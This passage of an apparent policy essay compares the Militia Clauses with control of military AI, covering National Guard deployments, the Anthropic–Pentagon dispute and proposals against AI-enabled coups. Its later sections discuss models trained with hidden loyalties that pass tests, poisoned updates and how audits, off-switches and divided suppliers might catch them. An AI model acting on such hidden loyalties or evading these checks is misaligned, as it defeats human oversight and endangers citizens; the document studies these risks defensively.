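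The requirement is weak but has some value. A governor who gets the order in time can tell the President that local police have the situation under control, or can go to court before the troops move. Sending the order only to a subordinate deprives the governor of that chance. In October 2025 the administration told Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois directly to call up his Guard, or it would do so itself. He refused, and the administration called up the Guard that day.

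### Troops from another state

The phrase "through the governors" protects only the state whose Guard the President calls. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas readily agreed to lend his guardsmen for Chicago, and the law gave Governor Pritzker of Illinois no part in that decision. After a judge blocked Trump from using Oregon's guardsmen in Portland, he sent California guardsmen toward the city, and she extended her order to cover them.

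Stitt, who had sued over the vaccine order, was one of the few Republican governors to object to the Texas deployment. He said that Oklahomans would have been furious if Illinois had sent troops to their state under President Joe Biden. The federal government's answer is that guardsmen in federal service are federal soldiers, whom the President can station in any state without its permission, as Lincoln did with volunteers in Virginia. That is correct if the President called them up lawfully, but after *Trump v. Illinois* the Texas guardsmen had no more authority to patrol Chicago than the Illinois guardsmen did.

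The harder case is when guardsmen stay under their own governor. Title 32 lets a governor order them to perform federally funded duties at the request of the President or the defense secretary. Because they are not in federal service, the Posse Comitatus Act does not apply to them. In August 2025 Trump began using this arrangement to bring guardsmen from several Republican-led states to Washington, D.C., where they joined the District's own Guard, which the President always commands. The force grew to more than 2,000.

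| Route | Who commands | Role of governors | Use in a state that objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| State duty | Home governor | Both states agree, usually under an interstate compact | No |
| Title 32 | Home governor, on a mission Washington requests and pays for | Home governor can refuse | Disputed |
| Section 12406 | President | Order goes through the home governor, who has no veto | Yes, if one of the three situations exists |
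| Insurrection Act | President | None, unless a state asks for help | Yes, if the Act's conditions are met |

In November 2025 Judge Jia Cobb ruled the Washington deployment unlawful, partly because the government had no authority to bring in guardsmen from other states for it. An appeals court let the troops stay while it considered the case, relying heavily on the District's status as federal territory with no sovereignty of its own. The court also suggested that sending one state's Guard into another state without consent would raise serious constitutional problems. Scripps News' *Appeals court presses Trump administration on legality of DC National Guard deployment* (2026) reports that the deployment had lasted more than a year when the court held a hearing on its legality in October 2026.

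The judges' concern is well founded. A governor has no authority outside his own state, and only Texas voters could punish a Texas governor for abuses his troops committed in Illinois. State command was supposed to keep soldiers answerable to the people they lived among, but troops sent to another state would be a state force only in legal form. The President could also choose the most willing governors, so one governor's refusal would hardly matter.

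### How the Insurrection Act bypasses these limits

Most of the limits in section 12406 do not apply if a President uses the Insurrection Act, as Eisenhower did at Little Rock. The Act lets him use the regular military and the Guard against insurrection, or against certain obstructions of federal law and violations of constitutional rights. It requires a proclamation telling the people involved to disperse, but does not require him to send orders through governors. It is also an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act. Invoking it lawfully would give a President the authority that the government could not identify in *Trump v. Illinois*, and he could use the army without first showing that it was insufficient.

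*The Insurrection Act, Explained* (Goitein 2022) calls the law vague and the power it grants broad, but says it is "not a blank check." How much the law limits the President depends largely on how courts read it. *Why the Insurrection Act's Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly* (Braver and Desai 2026) argues from the drafting history that Congress placed substantial limits on the President. The government would have a better claim to deference here than under section 12406, because part of the Act depends on what the President "considers" to be true, and *Martin v. Mott* interpreted an ancestor of both laws. *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History* (Braver 2026) says that a court must study the law's development before deciding how far to defer.

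Congress could settle much of this. *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work* (McCord, 2026) proposes replacing the present laws with a single statute with enforceable limits and judicial review. The statute would need an exception so that nobody has to wait for the consent of a governor like Faubus. But Congress has written a rule of this kind before, in 1792, when it required a judge's certificate.

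## Who writes the rules and who gives the orders for military AI

The Defense Department writes the main American rule on autonomous weapons and also commands the forces that use them. Private companies run the training that produces the behavior of the AI models it buys. Congress, which prescribed the militia's drill in 1792, has so far mostly asked the Department for reports. In 2026 one supplier, Anthropic, refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its model, and the government tried to cut the company off from all federal and defense business. The Department now calls itself the Department of War, as do the court papers in the dispute.

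### The Pentagon's rule for its own weapons

The Department of Defense sets the rule for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. A missile that homes in on a ship an officer has chosen is semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches an area and chooses its own target is autonomous. Governments have not agreed on an international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, so the directive's definition determines which weapons get the closest scrutiny in American forces.

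The directive permits autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use in the field. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these approvals when the military need is urgent, but cannot waive the separate legal review. All these officials work under the secretary of defense, who also passes the President's orders to the commands that would use the weapon.

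The Department has never clearly defined "appropriate," as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out. Loose wording is practical because a ship's defenses may have to fire at incoming missiles faster than a person can decide, while an attack on a building usually leaves more time. But loose wording also lets the organization that wants a weapon decide how much human judgment the weapon needs.

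The Department can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the secretary 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* urged the Department to use the update to tighten its definitions, because people routinely confuse the different kinds of autonomous weapon. The deadline passed in early September, and the Department appears not to have published a new version by early December.

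Congress has required the Department to report changes to the directive and, each year, the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and fielded. The weapons must also comply with the law of war, which the Department cannot waive, but that law does not specify how much human control a weapon needs.

### What the companies control

A developer shapes a model partly through model rules, a written statement of how the system should behave and whose instructions it should follow. Anthropic published its rules for Claude in January 2026, in *Claude's new constitution*, and uses them in training. The constitution covers the general-access versions of Claude. Since March 2025 the military has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, so readers cannot assume that Anthropic trained the military's model to follow all of the constitution.

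Claude Gov shares some of the commercial Claude's protections. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection in the commercial model in her August 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect harmful use and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the safeguards can only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The usage policy for military customers was also looser and allowed offensive cyber operations.

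In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. This is a small example of how a developer's general rules can stop a government task even though nobody at the company has decided to stop it.

After delivery, Anthropic has almost no control over a military model. Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot read the Department's prompts, alter a deployed model, or shut it down. To change the model's behavior, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Department and its cloud providers test before approving. Anthropic does not supervise those tests. It also has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, so the limits that caused the dispute were promises in a contract.

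### Two limits and "all lawful uses"

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department had nevertheless given the company a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

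That fall, the two sides began discussing a wider deployment on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses." On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every Department contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

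Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that AI made possible forms of monitoring that existing law had not been written to address. The company's case was stronger where it rested on reliability, because a manufacturer has expertise on whether its product works but no special authority on what the law should forbid.

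Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement," according to the radio station WFMD. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the military little in practice. But the Department did not want to depend on a supplier's reading of those limits. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. An officer in the middle of an operation could not reasonably wait for that call. Lin, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

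Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that the Department had many other suppliers that had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defense work. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the Department would be treating Claude as too dangerous to use while insisting that it could not do without it.

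President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology more than an hour before the deadline. Agencies such as the Defense Department got six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defense. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." Yet on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

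OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a staff memo that soon became public, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater." OpenAI was a rival that had just taken his company's place, which is a reason to treat his judgment with some caution. But Hegseth's January order made "any lawful use" the standard term for all suppliers, which left them little room to write their own limits.

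### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Michael had warned in March that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. A week later, after the company had shown that it could do neither, he warned only about model updates. The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

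Lin found no evidence for that fear. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, while they called the company a threat. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it, although the Department remained free to buy AI from another company.

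The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, was hearing the challenge under the second law. In an April order, which Reason reprints, its judges traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two uses. They declined to suspend the designation, partly because they did not want to manage how the Department obtained AI during an active military conflict. In May, the Pentagon still argued that the company might cut off its AI at any time, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

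On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorized national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority left it to the secretary to balance the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had said at the May hearing that she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" by the company (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

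Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws, but the judges disagreed about how much evidence the government needed. The majority in Washington had a fair point, since tests can miss a flaw a developer has trained into a model, and the Department cannot wait for a model to fail in combat before it has proof. But every developer could do what Katsas described, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms. A company planning sabotage would also have had good reason to sign the contract quietly instead of arguing about it for three months.

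The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar the use of Claude in defense work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for using dictionary definitions to interpret key parts of the law when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

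### An elected government or a second rule-setter

Hegseth said that the President and the American people should determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives." Thayer (2026) makes the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Voters can remove a President but not Amodei. Another company could use the same kind of contract to impose limits that most Americans would reject, or to favor one side in a war.

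Amodei did not dispute that the Department makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A company's refusal to sell is not a veto while the Department can buy a comparable model elsewhere. It would come close to a veto if only that company had a model good enough for the job, or if all the leading companies refused together.

Hegseth's principle conflicts with another, that commanders should not write the only limits on their own weapons. The phrase "all lawful uses" implies that the law will set the limits, but the most specific limits on autonomous weapons are in a directive that the Department can revise and partly waive. On that subject, the Department was therefore promising little more than to follow its own current policy. The phrase means more for surveillance, because the Constitution and several statutes restrict what the government may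 collect about Americans. Courts can enforce those restrictions, although people seldom learn that an agency has secretly watched them.

The two principles conflict only when a company is the one body outside the military that sets limits. A legislature can satisfy both because it is elected and does not command troops. Clause 16 gave Congress that role for the militia. Congress could have settled much of the argument between Hegseth and Amodei by writing its own limits into law, and both could then have accepted "all lawful uses" with less at stake.

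### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee included such limits in its draft of the yearly defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which it finished on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association reports that the limits largely follow a bill by Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted them into the main text. The draft also includes substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia.

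The draft would put the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and define the standard in more detail. Systems would have to let people supervise them, stop them and take manual control, and would have to record how they selected targets. The Department would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that the weapons worked against enemies who adapt, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two thirds.

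The draft prohibits the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." The ban has no exceptions, so executive officials could not waive it, and only a new law could lift it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had also proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee did not include that ban.

The other rules would leave the Department more freedom. The committee accepted lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Department to "maximize uses" of the new technology. Officials would still decide how much human judgment was appropriate, and the standards for weapons would include the Department's own policy. The draft would also write the existing review of new weapons into law. The deputy secretary might still be able to waive most of that review in an emergency unless Congress changed its terms, but the Department could no longer abolish it by issuing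 a new directive. The draft is less specific than rival Democratic proposals about domestic surveillance, the subject of Anthropic's other limit.

| Rule | Where it stands | Who could set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate human judgment over the use of force | Directive 3000.09; the Senate draft would make it law | Now the Department, by revising the directive; under the draft, only Congress, though officials would still apply the word "appropriate" |
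| Senior review of new autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09; the Senate draft would make it law | Now the deputy secretary, in cases of urgent need; under the draft, possibly the same |
| No AI decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Senate draft | Only Congress |
| No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare with Claude | Anthropic's usage policy | Anthropic, by agreeing to an exception |

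None of the draft rules is binding yet. The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the bill on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed a version, but the Senate's version was still the committee's draft (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Both chambers have to pass the same text, so negotiators could weaken or drop the Senate committee's AI rules.

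The Senate draft would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, responsible for their doctrine, joint training and use in operations. Hegseth announced a similar body, Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September. Vincent (2026) writes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command of this type needs authorization from Congress. But on 30 November the officials planning Hegseth's command wrote that, if Congress passed no law, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." They intend to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by October.

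Under the Senate's plan, a single headquarters would write the doctrine for autonomous forces and help direct their use. There is a good military case for combining these tasks, because drone tactics change quickly and the people who use the machines learn first what works. But the plan would also bring the rule-setter and the commander closer together, in the same bill that limits what either may do.

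### Comparison with the militia

| Power | Militia outside federal service, 1792 | Military AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standing rules | Congress | The Defense Department, with a few duties set by Congress |
| Training | States drilled the men in the federal system | Companies train the models, and the Department tests them |
| Choosing who leads | States appointed the officers | The President appoints officers, with the Senate's consent for senior ranks; the Department chooses the models |
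| Command | The governor | The President, through the secretary of defense |
| Moving the force into federal service | The President, on conditions that Congress had set | No such step, because the systems are federal from the start |

The executive branch holds most of the powers that the Militia Clauses divided. It writes the rules for autonomous weapons, grants the exceptions, selects the models and gives the orders. Congress controls the money and could take back the power to write the rules at any time, as it could with the militia. Only the training of the models is done mainly outside the executive branch.

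A developer has more freedom in training a model than a state had in training its militia, because no federal law prescribes what a company must teach a model. The militia's drill was public, so anyone in 1792 could read what a militiaman was supposed to learn. Anthropic's published constitution similarly describes what the ordinary Claude is supposed to learn, but it does not cover specialized models such as Claude Gov.

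In other respects the developer is much weaker than a state was. A colonel appointed by Massachusetts went into the field with his regiment, heard each order and could refuse it. Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude to do, so it can refuse only in advance, by declining a contract or training the model to reject certain tasks. The D.C. Circuit has accepted the fear of secret changes in training as a ground for excluding a supplier. A company is also easier to replace than a state. When Governor Strong refused to supply men in 1812, President Madison had to look elsewhere, while the Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI within hours of breaking with Anthropic.

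## Rebuilding the division for AI-operated forces

The militia could restrain a government because the government needed its men, and the men or their officers might refuse. AI-operated forces could end that dependence. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They write that even dictators have had to rely on soldiers, officials and workers. If AI systems replaced these people and obeyed one leader, that leader could seize a country without persuading anyone to help.

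A leader might get such a force openly. The head of state commands the military, so he has a respectable reason to insist that its AI systems obey him, and in a crisis few people would have time to argue. Forethought also describes a hidden route in which a developer supplies systems that pass the military's tests but secretly serve someone else. Experiments with models that conceal their goals suggest that developers can train hidden loyalties into AI systems. A coup would not require automating the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other troops did not intervene.

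Soldiers' refusals still matter in modern states. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites the South Korean commanders who refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024 and probably prevented something worse. An authoritarian government may see such refusals as a reason to automate. According to War Room (2024), a U.S. Army War College publication, military AI appeals to such governments partly because it reduces their dependence on soldiers who might one day challenge them.

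In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says it might be completely legal in the United States today to program robot soldiers to follow only the President. He puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the country at about 10 percent, a number he calls "very made up." O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) note in *Law-Following AI* that human soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the commander in chief. Unlike machines, human soldiers can also go to prison for what they do.

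### Counterparts of the militia powers

Each power in the Militia Clauses has a rough counterpart in an AI-operated force.

| Militia power | Counterpart | What its holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplining | Writing the model rules | Decide which orders every unit should refuse |
| Training the men | The training run that produces the model, and any later retraining | Make the units follow the rules, or quietly make them follow something else |
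| Appointing officers | Deciding who may give a unit orders | Choose people who would hold a unit back |
| Organizing | Setting the number and size of units | Limit the force under any one person |
| Calling forth | Activating a unit or moving it to another commander | Decide when and for what purpose it may act |
| Arming | Supplying machines, chips and computing power | Keep a unit running or starve it |

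Appointment is the hardest part of the division to apply to AI-operated forces. A militia captain decided how to carry out an order and could also refuse it. In an AI-operated unit, the model makes many of the decisions about how to carry out orders, so choosing a model is a little like choosing an officer. But the states' control over the militia came from their officers' ability to refuse orders, and a model refuses only what its training has led it to refuse. The closest equivalent to a state's right to appoint colonels is therefore the right to decide whose orders a unit accepts. This right gives the state little control if the President can send orders directly to the machines.

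The power to activate units includes the power to switch them off. Forethought recommends that autonomous weapons have a remote off-switch that humans control and that works even if the model misbehaves. A governor who held the switch could keep a unit at home, as Caleb Strong did with his companies in 1812. But if the president held the switches for all the units, he could disable the ones most likely to oppose him.

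Arming a force now brings more control over it than it did in 1792, when a farmer bought his own musket and kept it at home. An AI-operated unit may need data centers, chips and spare parts that somebody else owns. If the owners withhold them, its commander could have full legal authority over machines that do not work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centers and the essential parts of the chip supply across democratic countries to keep power from concentrating in a few hands. The same reasoning would apply to regions within a country if their governments commanded their own units.

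### Two ways to divide the powers

Daus sorts the militia's restraints into federalism checks, which depend on the states, and a separation-of-powers check, which depends on Congress. A country could build either kind into an AI-operated force.

Under the separation-of-powers design, the legislature writes the model rules and the executive commands the units. A president could order a strike but could not change the list of orders that the units must refuse. Congress could set the rules by ordinary statute, and Forethought's policy list suggests using the defense bill, since it has to pass every year. Possible rules include geofencing, which stops a weapon from working outside a set area, and limits on how much autonomous force one person may command.

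Much of what Congress has considered so far relies on orders to officials. *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, describes a bill that would forbid the Defense Department to use AI in three ways, including for nuclear launch and domestic mass surveillance. Such a ban protects people only as long as officials obey it, whereas a rule that developers train into the units is supposed to hold even when officials do not. The separation-of-powers design needs trained rules, and it needs someone outside the executive branch to check that the training worked. The design also leaves a single chain of command, so if the model rules contain a gap, one person can exploit it with every unit.

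Under the federalism design, a central body still writes the rules, but separate authorities command the units. This is much closer to clause 16. A plotter who found a gap in the rules would still have to win over several commanders. But more people could misuse a unit.

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for AI forces under the American states. Golden argues in *The Dormant Second Amendment* for reviving independent state militias, but he means militias of people. A state that bought a robot regiment might need Congress's consent to keep it in peacetime. Article I, section 10, of the Constitution requires that consent for troops, and a court would have to decide whether the machines were troops or a militia's equipment.

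Forethought proposes a milder version inside the existing military. Lower-ranking officers would each control a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general could use a large force only by going through human subordinates. This would be far easier to set up than state forces. But the same government that might misuse the weapons would also appoint those officers, and a president could fill the posts with loyal people over time. A governor, by contrast, answers to the state's voters, and the President cannot dismiss him.

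### Where the existing proposals fit

Law-following AI belongs mostly to the separation-of-powers design. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI systems in sensitive government work to serve their superiors but refuse illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out legal ones. Statutes Congress has already passed would then supply many of the rules for the models.

Their argument depends on the claim that punishment after the event would do little. They imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny medicine to a prisoner who was rude to a guard, and the prisoner goes blind. The prisoner can sue a human warden. If an AI system did the same thing, there might be nobody to sue, because the system is not a legal person, the medical staff were deceived, and the state may be immune. They therefore want the government to test such systems before using them and to exclude any that do not reliably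 follow the law. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), few of the forty-odd scholars who met in Cambridge disputed that liability would deter government AI less than it deters human officials.

The same report acknowledges the main weakness, that developers do not yet know how to make an AI system reliably do what its user intends. Making it reliably obey the law is unlikely to be easier. The law may also permit too much. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI does them at great speed or scale. Machines watching every public street would threaten liberty in a way that one soldier watching one street hardly does. Forethought adds that some steps toward a coup, such as giving a model a secret loyalty, may not be illegal and would need their own ban.

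More tentatively, Forethought suggests that AI weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, and that only human soldiers should deal with a rebellion at home. Soldiers could then still refuse orders in the situation where refusal has mattered most. The proposal is almost the reverse of clause 15, which calls out the militia mainly for domestic trouble, but both are meant to ensure that the people doing the coercing can refuse. The ban would work only while the human army remained strong enough to deal with a rebellion, and a president might still try to evade it by describing a crowd as invaders.

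A cap on how much force one person can direct is a rule of organization and would work under either design. Lawmakers would struggle to set the limit, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup. Forethought also proposes requiring several people to approve large operations. This protects individual decisions but does not determine who writes the rules.

The remaining proposals divide the training. Buying AI from several independent developers would prevent one corrupt supplier from corrupting every unit. Under separation of duties, different human teams would control different stages of a model's development, even after AI does most of the work. Outside auditors would look for hidden loyalties, with access to the model's internal workings, its training data and preferably the code used to train it. Regular army inspectors once played a similar role for the Guard, though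 they could see most of what they needed to know on a parade ground.

An auditor may also have weaker AI than the company it examines, and so miss what the company has hidden. An audit adds little independence if the Pentagon chooses the supplier, runs the tests and commands the units. Forethought's list includes giving the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, more capacity to examine AI in national security agencies. That would give some of the checking to the branch that is supposed to write the rules.

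### Ten commanders and a shared model

A hypothetical example shows how much separate command depends on separate training. Suppose ten commanders each control one AI unit, and an unlawful order needs six units to succeed. Each commander has a 10 percent chance of obeying it, whatever the others do.

There are 210 ways to pick six commanders out of ten, so the chance that exactly six join is 210 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9⁴, or about 0.0138 percent. Adding the chances of seven, eight, nine and ten brings the total to about 0.015 percent, roughly one in 6,800.

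If there is also a 5 percent chance that all ten units run a model with a flaw or hidden loyalty that makes them comply regardless of their commanders, the total risk becomes 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.00015), or about 5 percent. That is about 340 times the earlier figure. Nearly all of the risk now comes from the model, so it would remain at 5 percent even if all ten commanders were incorruptible.

Separate models reduce the risk, but how much depends heavily on how the units share them. In the table, each model has an independent 5 percent chance of a flaw.

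| Arrangement | Chance that at least six units comply |
|---|---|
| Ten commanders, no flawed models | 0.015% |
| One model for all ten units | 5.0% |
| Two models, five units each | 4.2% |
| Five models, two units each | 0.47% |
| Two models in every unit, either able to stop it | 0.26% |
| Ten models, one unit each | 0.12% |

Splitting the force between two suppliers hardly helps, because one flawed model gives the plotter five of the six units needed, and at least one of the other five commanders joins 41 percent of the time. Putting both models into every unit works much better. Davidson suggests a similar arrangement in the AXRP interview, where one company's system controls a robot and another company's system can shut it down. But either system can also stop the robot by mistake, perhaps in the middle of a battle.

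The figures for separate models assume that every flaw would serve the same plotter, so they overstate the danger if the hidden loyalties are to rival plotters. They understate it in other ways. Forethought warns that several suppliers may all use AI from a single project to design their systems. If that created even a 1 percent chance that all ten models were corrupted together, the risk would be about 1.1 percent with ten suppliers, and adding more could not bring it below 1 percent. Separate models also would not fix a bad rule, since ten loyal models would all carry out an order that the common rules wrongly allowed. The human commanders may not be independent either. In 1923, none of the Bavarian units refused Lossow's pledge.

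The number six could also be badly wrong. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that coups succeed by convincing the rest of the army that they have already won. He thinks a loyal 10 percent of an AI force could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. In the example, one unit would then suffice, and the chance that at least one of the ten commanders joins is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single commander of the whole force. Dividing command therefore makes a coup more likely, because it gives more people the opportunity, unless the other units are willing to stop the one that breaks the law.

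### Training that shapes judgment

The militia analogy is weakest on training. Steuben's drill manual did not teach a man whether to fire on his neighbors, and Congress could not control the parts of his life that did. The rules for an AI model cover its skills, its allegiance and much of its moral judgment, and the training run tries to instill all of these together. Whoever sets the rules for an AI-operated force would therefore be far more powerful than Congress was in 1792. Edmund Randolph trusted the people not to oppress themselves, but that reassurance would not extend to an AI-operated force, because the machines would not be part of the people.

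People with the same training can still disagree. Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, recall Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who landed at My Lai in 1968 to protect Vietnamese villagers from the American soldiers killing them. He told his crew to shoot the soldiers if they fired on the villagers. The same army had trained Thompson and the men he confronted. A thousand copies of one model would be much more likely to reach the same judgment, whether that was to protect the villagers or to kill them.

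That could be an advantage if the training worked. Probasco and Jang ask whether a future drone could do what Thompson did, and they distinguish a machine adviser that soldiers can ignore from an enforcer that they cannot. A unit that only refuses to take part in a massacre falls between the two, since it limits its commander's choices without threatening anyone. Armies can also test a model with thousands of simulated unlawful orders before fielding it, which they cannot do with a colonel. A militia officer's loyalties became clear only in a real dispute, as Vermont's governor found in 1813. But a model with a well-hidden loyalty might pass all the simulated tests.

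Retraining causes the most trouble for the federalism design. If Congress gave every governor a unit but let the Pentagon update the models, a governor who held every password could still lose his unit overnight, because an update could teach it to disregard him. Forethought notes that any fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) could produce a system that acts against its original model rules. Whoever can retrain a unit may therefore be able to end its commander's independence without giving an order or dismissing anyone, which Congress could not do to a colonel from Massachusetts.

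So the right to retrain has to be divided along with the right to command. Developers can take a digital fingerprint of a finished model, a short code calculated from its contents, and store copies of the fingerprint with several parties. A commander could then check that a unit still runs the version that the auditors examined. There also has to be a rule about whether commanders can refuse updates. If they can, some units will go into action with old faults, and a governor could block a repair out of spite. But if commanders have to accept every update, whoever issues the updates could use one to take the units from them. It might be enough to let a commander delay an update until outside testers confirm that it does not change whom the unit obeys.

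### Speed and conflicting orders

Dividing authority slows decisions, and a missile attack may leave no time for delay. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the Cuban missile crisis at ten times its real speed, so that it lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Fast weapons would create this kind of pressure, but his remark is also a reason to keep some decisions slow.

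The best reply is that most of the division is settled in advance. The rules and the list of commanders exist before a missile appears, and a ship's captain can have standing permission to shoot it down while needing further authority to send machines into a city. Domestic deployments seldom have to happen in seconds. The reply is less convincing when the rules have to change, because Congress passes a defense bill once a year and developers may replace their models more often. Congress could limit the problem by legislating on what changes slowly, such as who may retrain a unit and which orders it must refuse, and leaving the engineering to others.

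John Langdon worried in 1787 about the confusion of different authorities, and machines could make it worse. Forethought describes robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. The Guard's 1916 oath to obey the President and the governor didn't rank them either. Model rules can at least rank the authorities beforehand. This settles a simple clash between two people's orders, but helps little when both say the law is on their side.

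O'Keefe and colleagues leave two hard versions of this question open. The President can interpret the law for the executive branch, so it is unclear whether Congress could require units to refuse an order that he has declared lawful. If it could not, the President would be writing the rules for the forces he commands. The units might instead follow their best prediction of what a court would decide. But many disputes about executive power never reach a court, and a single trial judge might be able to change how every system in the country behaves. Congress could give only appeals courts that power, but this would add delay.

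*AI 2027*, a scenario that O'Keefe and colleagues quote, suggests that military AI could stay out of a genuine constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. Staying out would not be neutral, because inaction helps whoever moves first, which is Davidson's point about the passive 90 percent. Davidson also asks what an automated army should do if California declared independence illegally but with wide support. The United States began with an illegal separation. A human army would work out its answer during the crisis, but the designers of an AI-operated force will have built one in beforehand, perhaps without noticing.

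### Neglect, local abuse and foreign enemies

Congress could write good model rules and then let them decay, as it did with the militia laws. The consequences might be worse this time. When Congress neglected the militia, the states could fill some of the gap, but with military AI the executive branch would fill it, and the commander would set the rules by default. Lawmakers also know less about what they are supposed to supervise, and according to Forethought's list, legislatures often lack the access and capacity to oversee this work.

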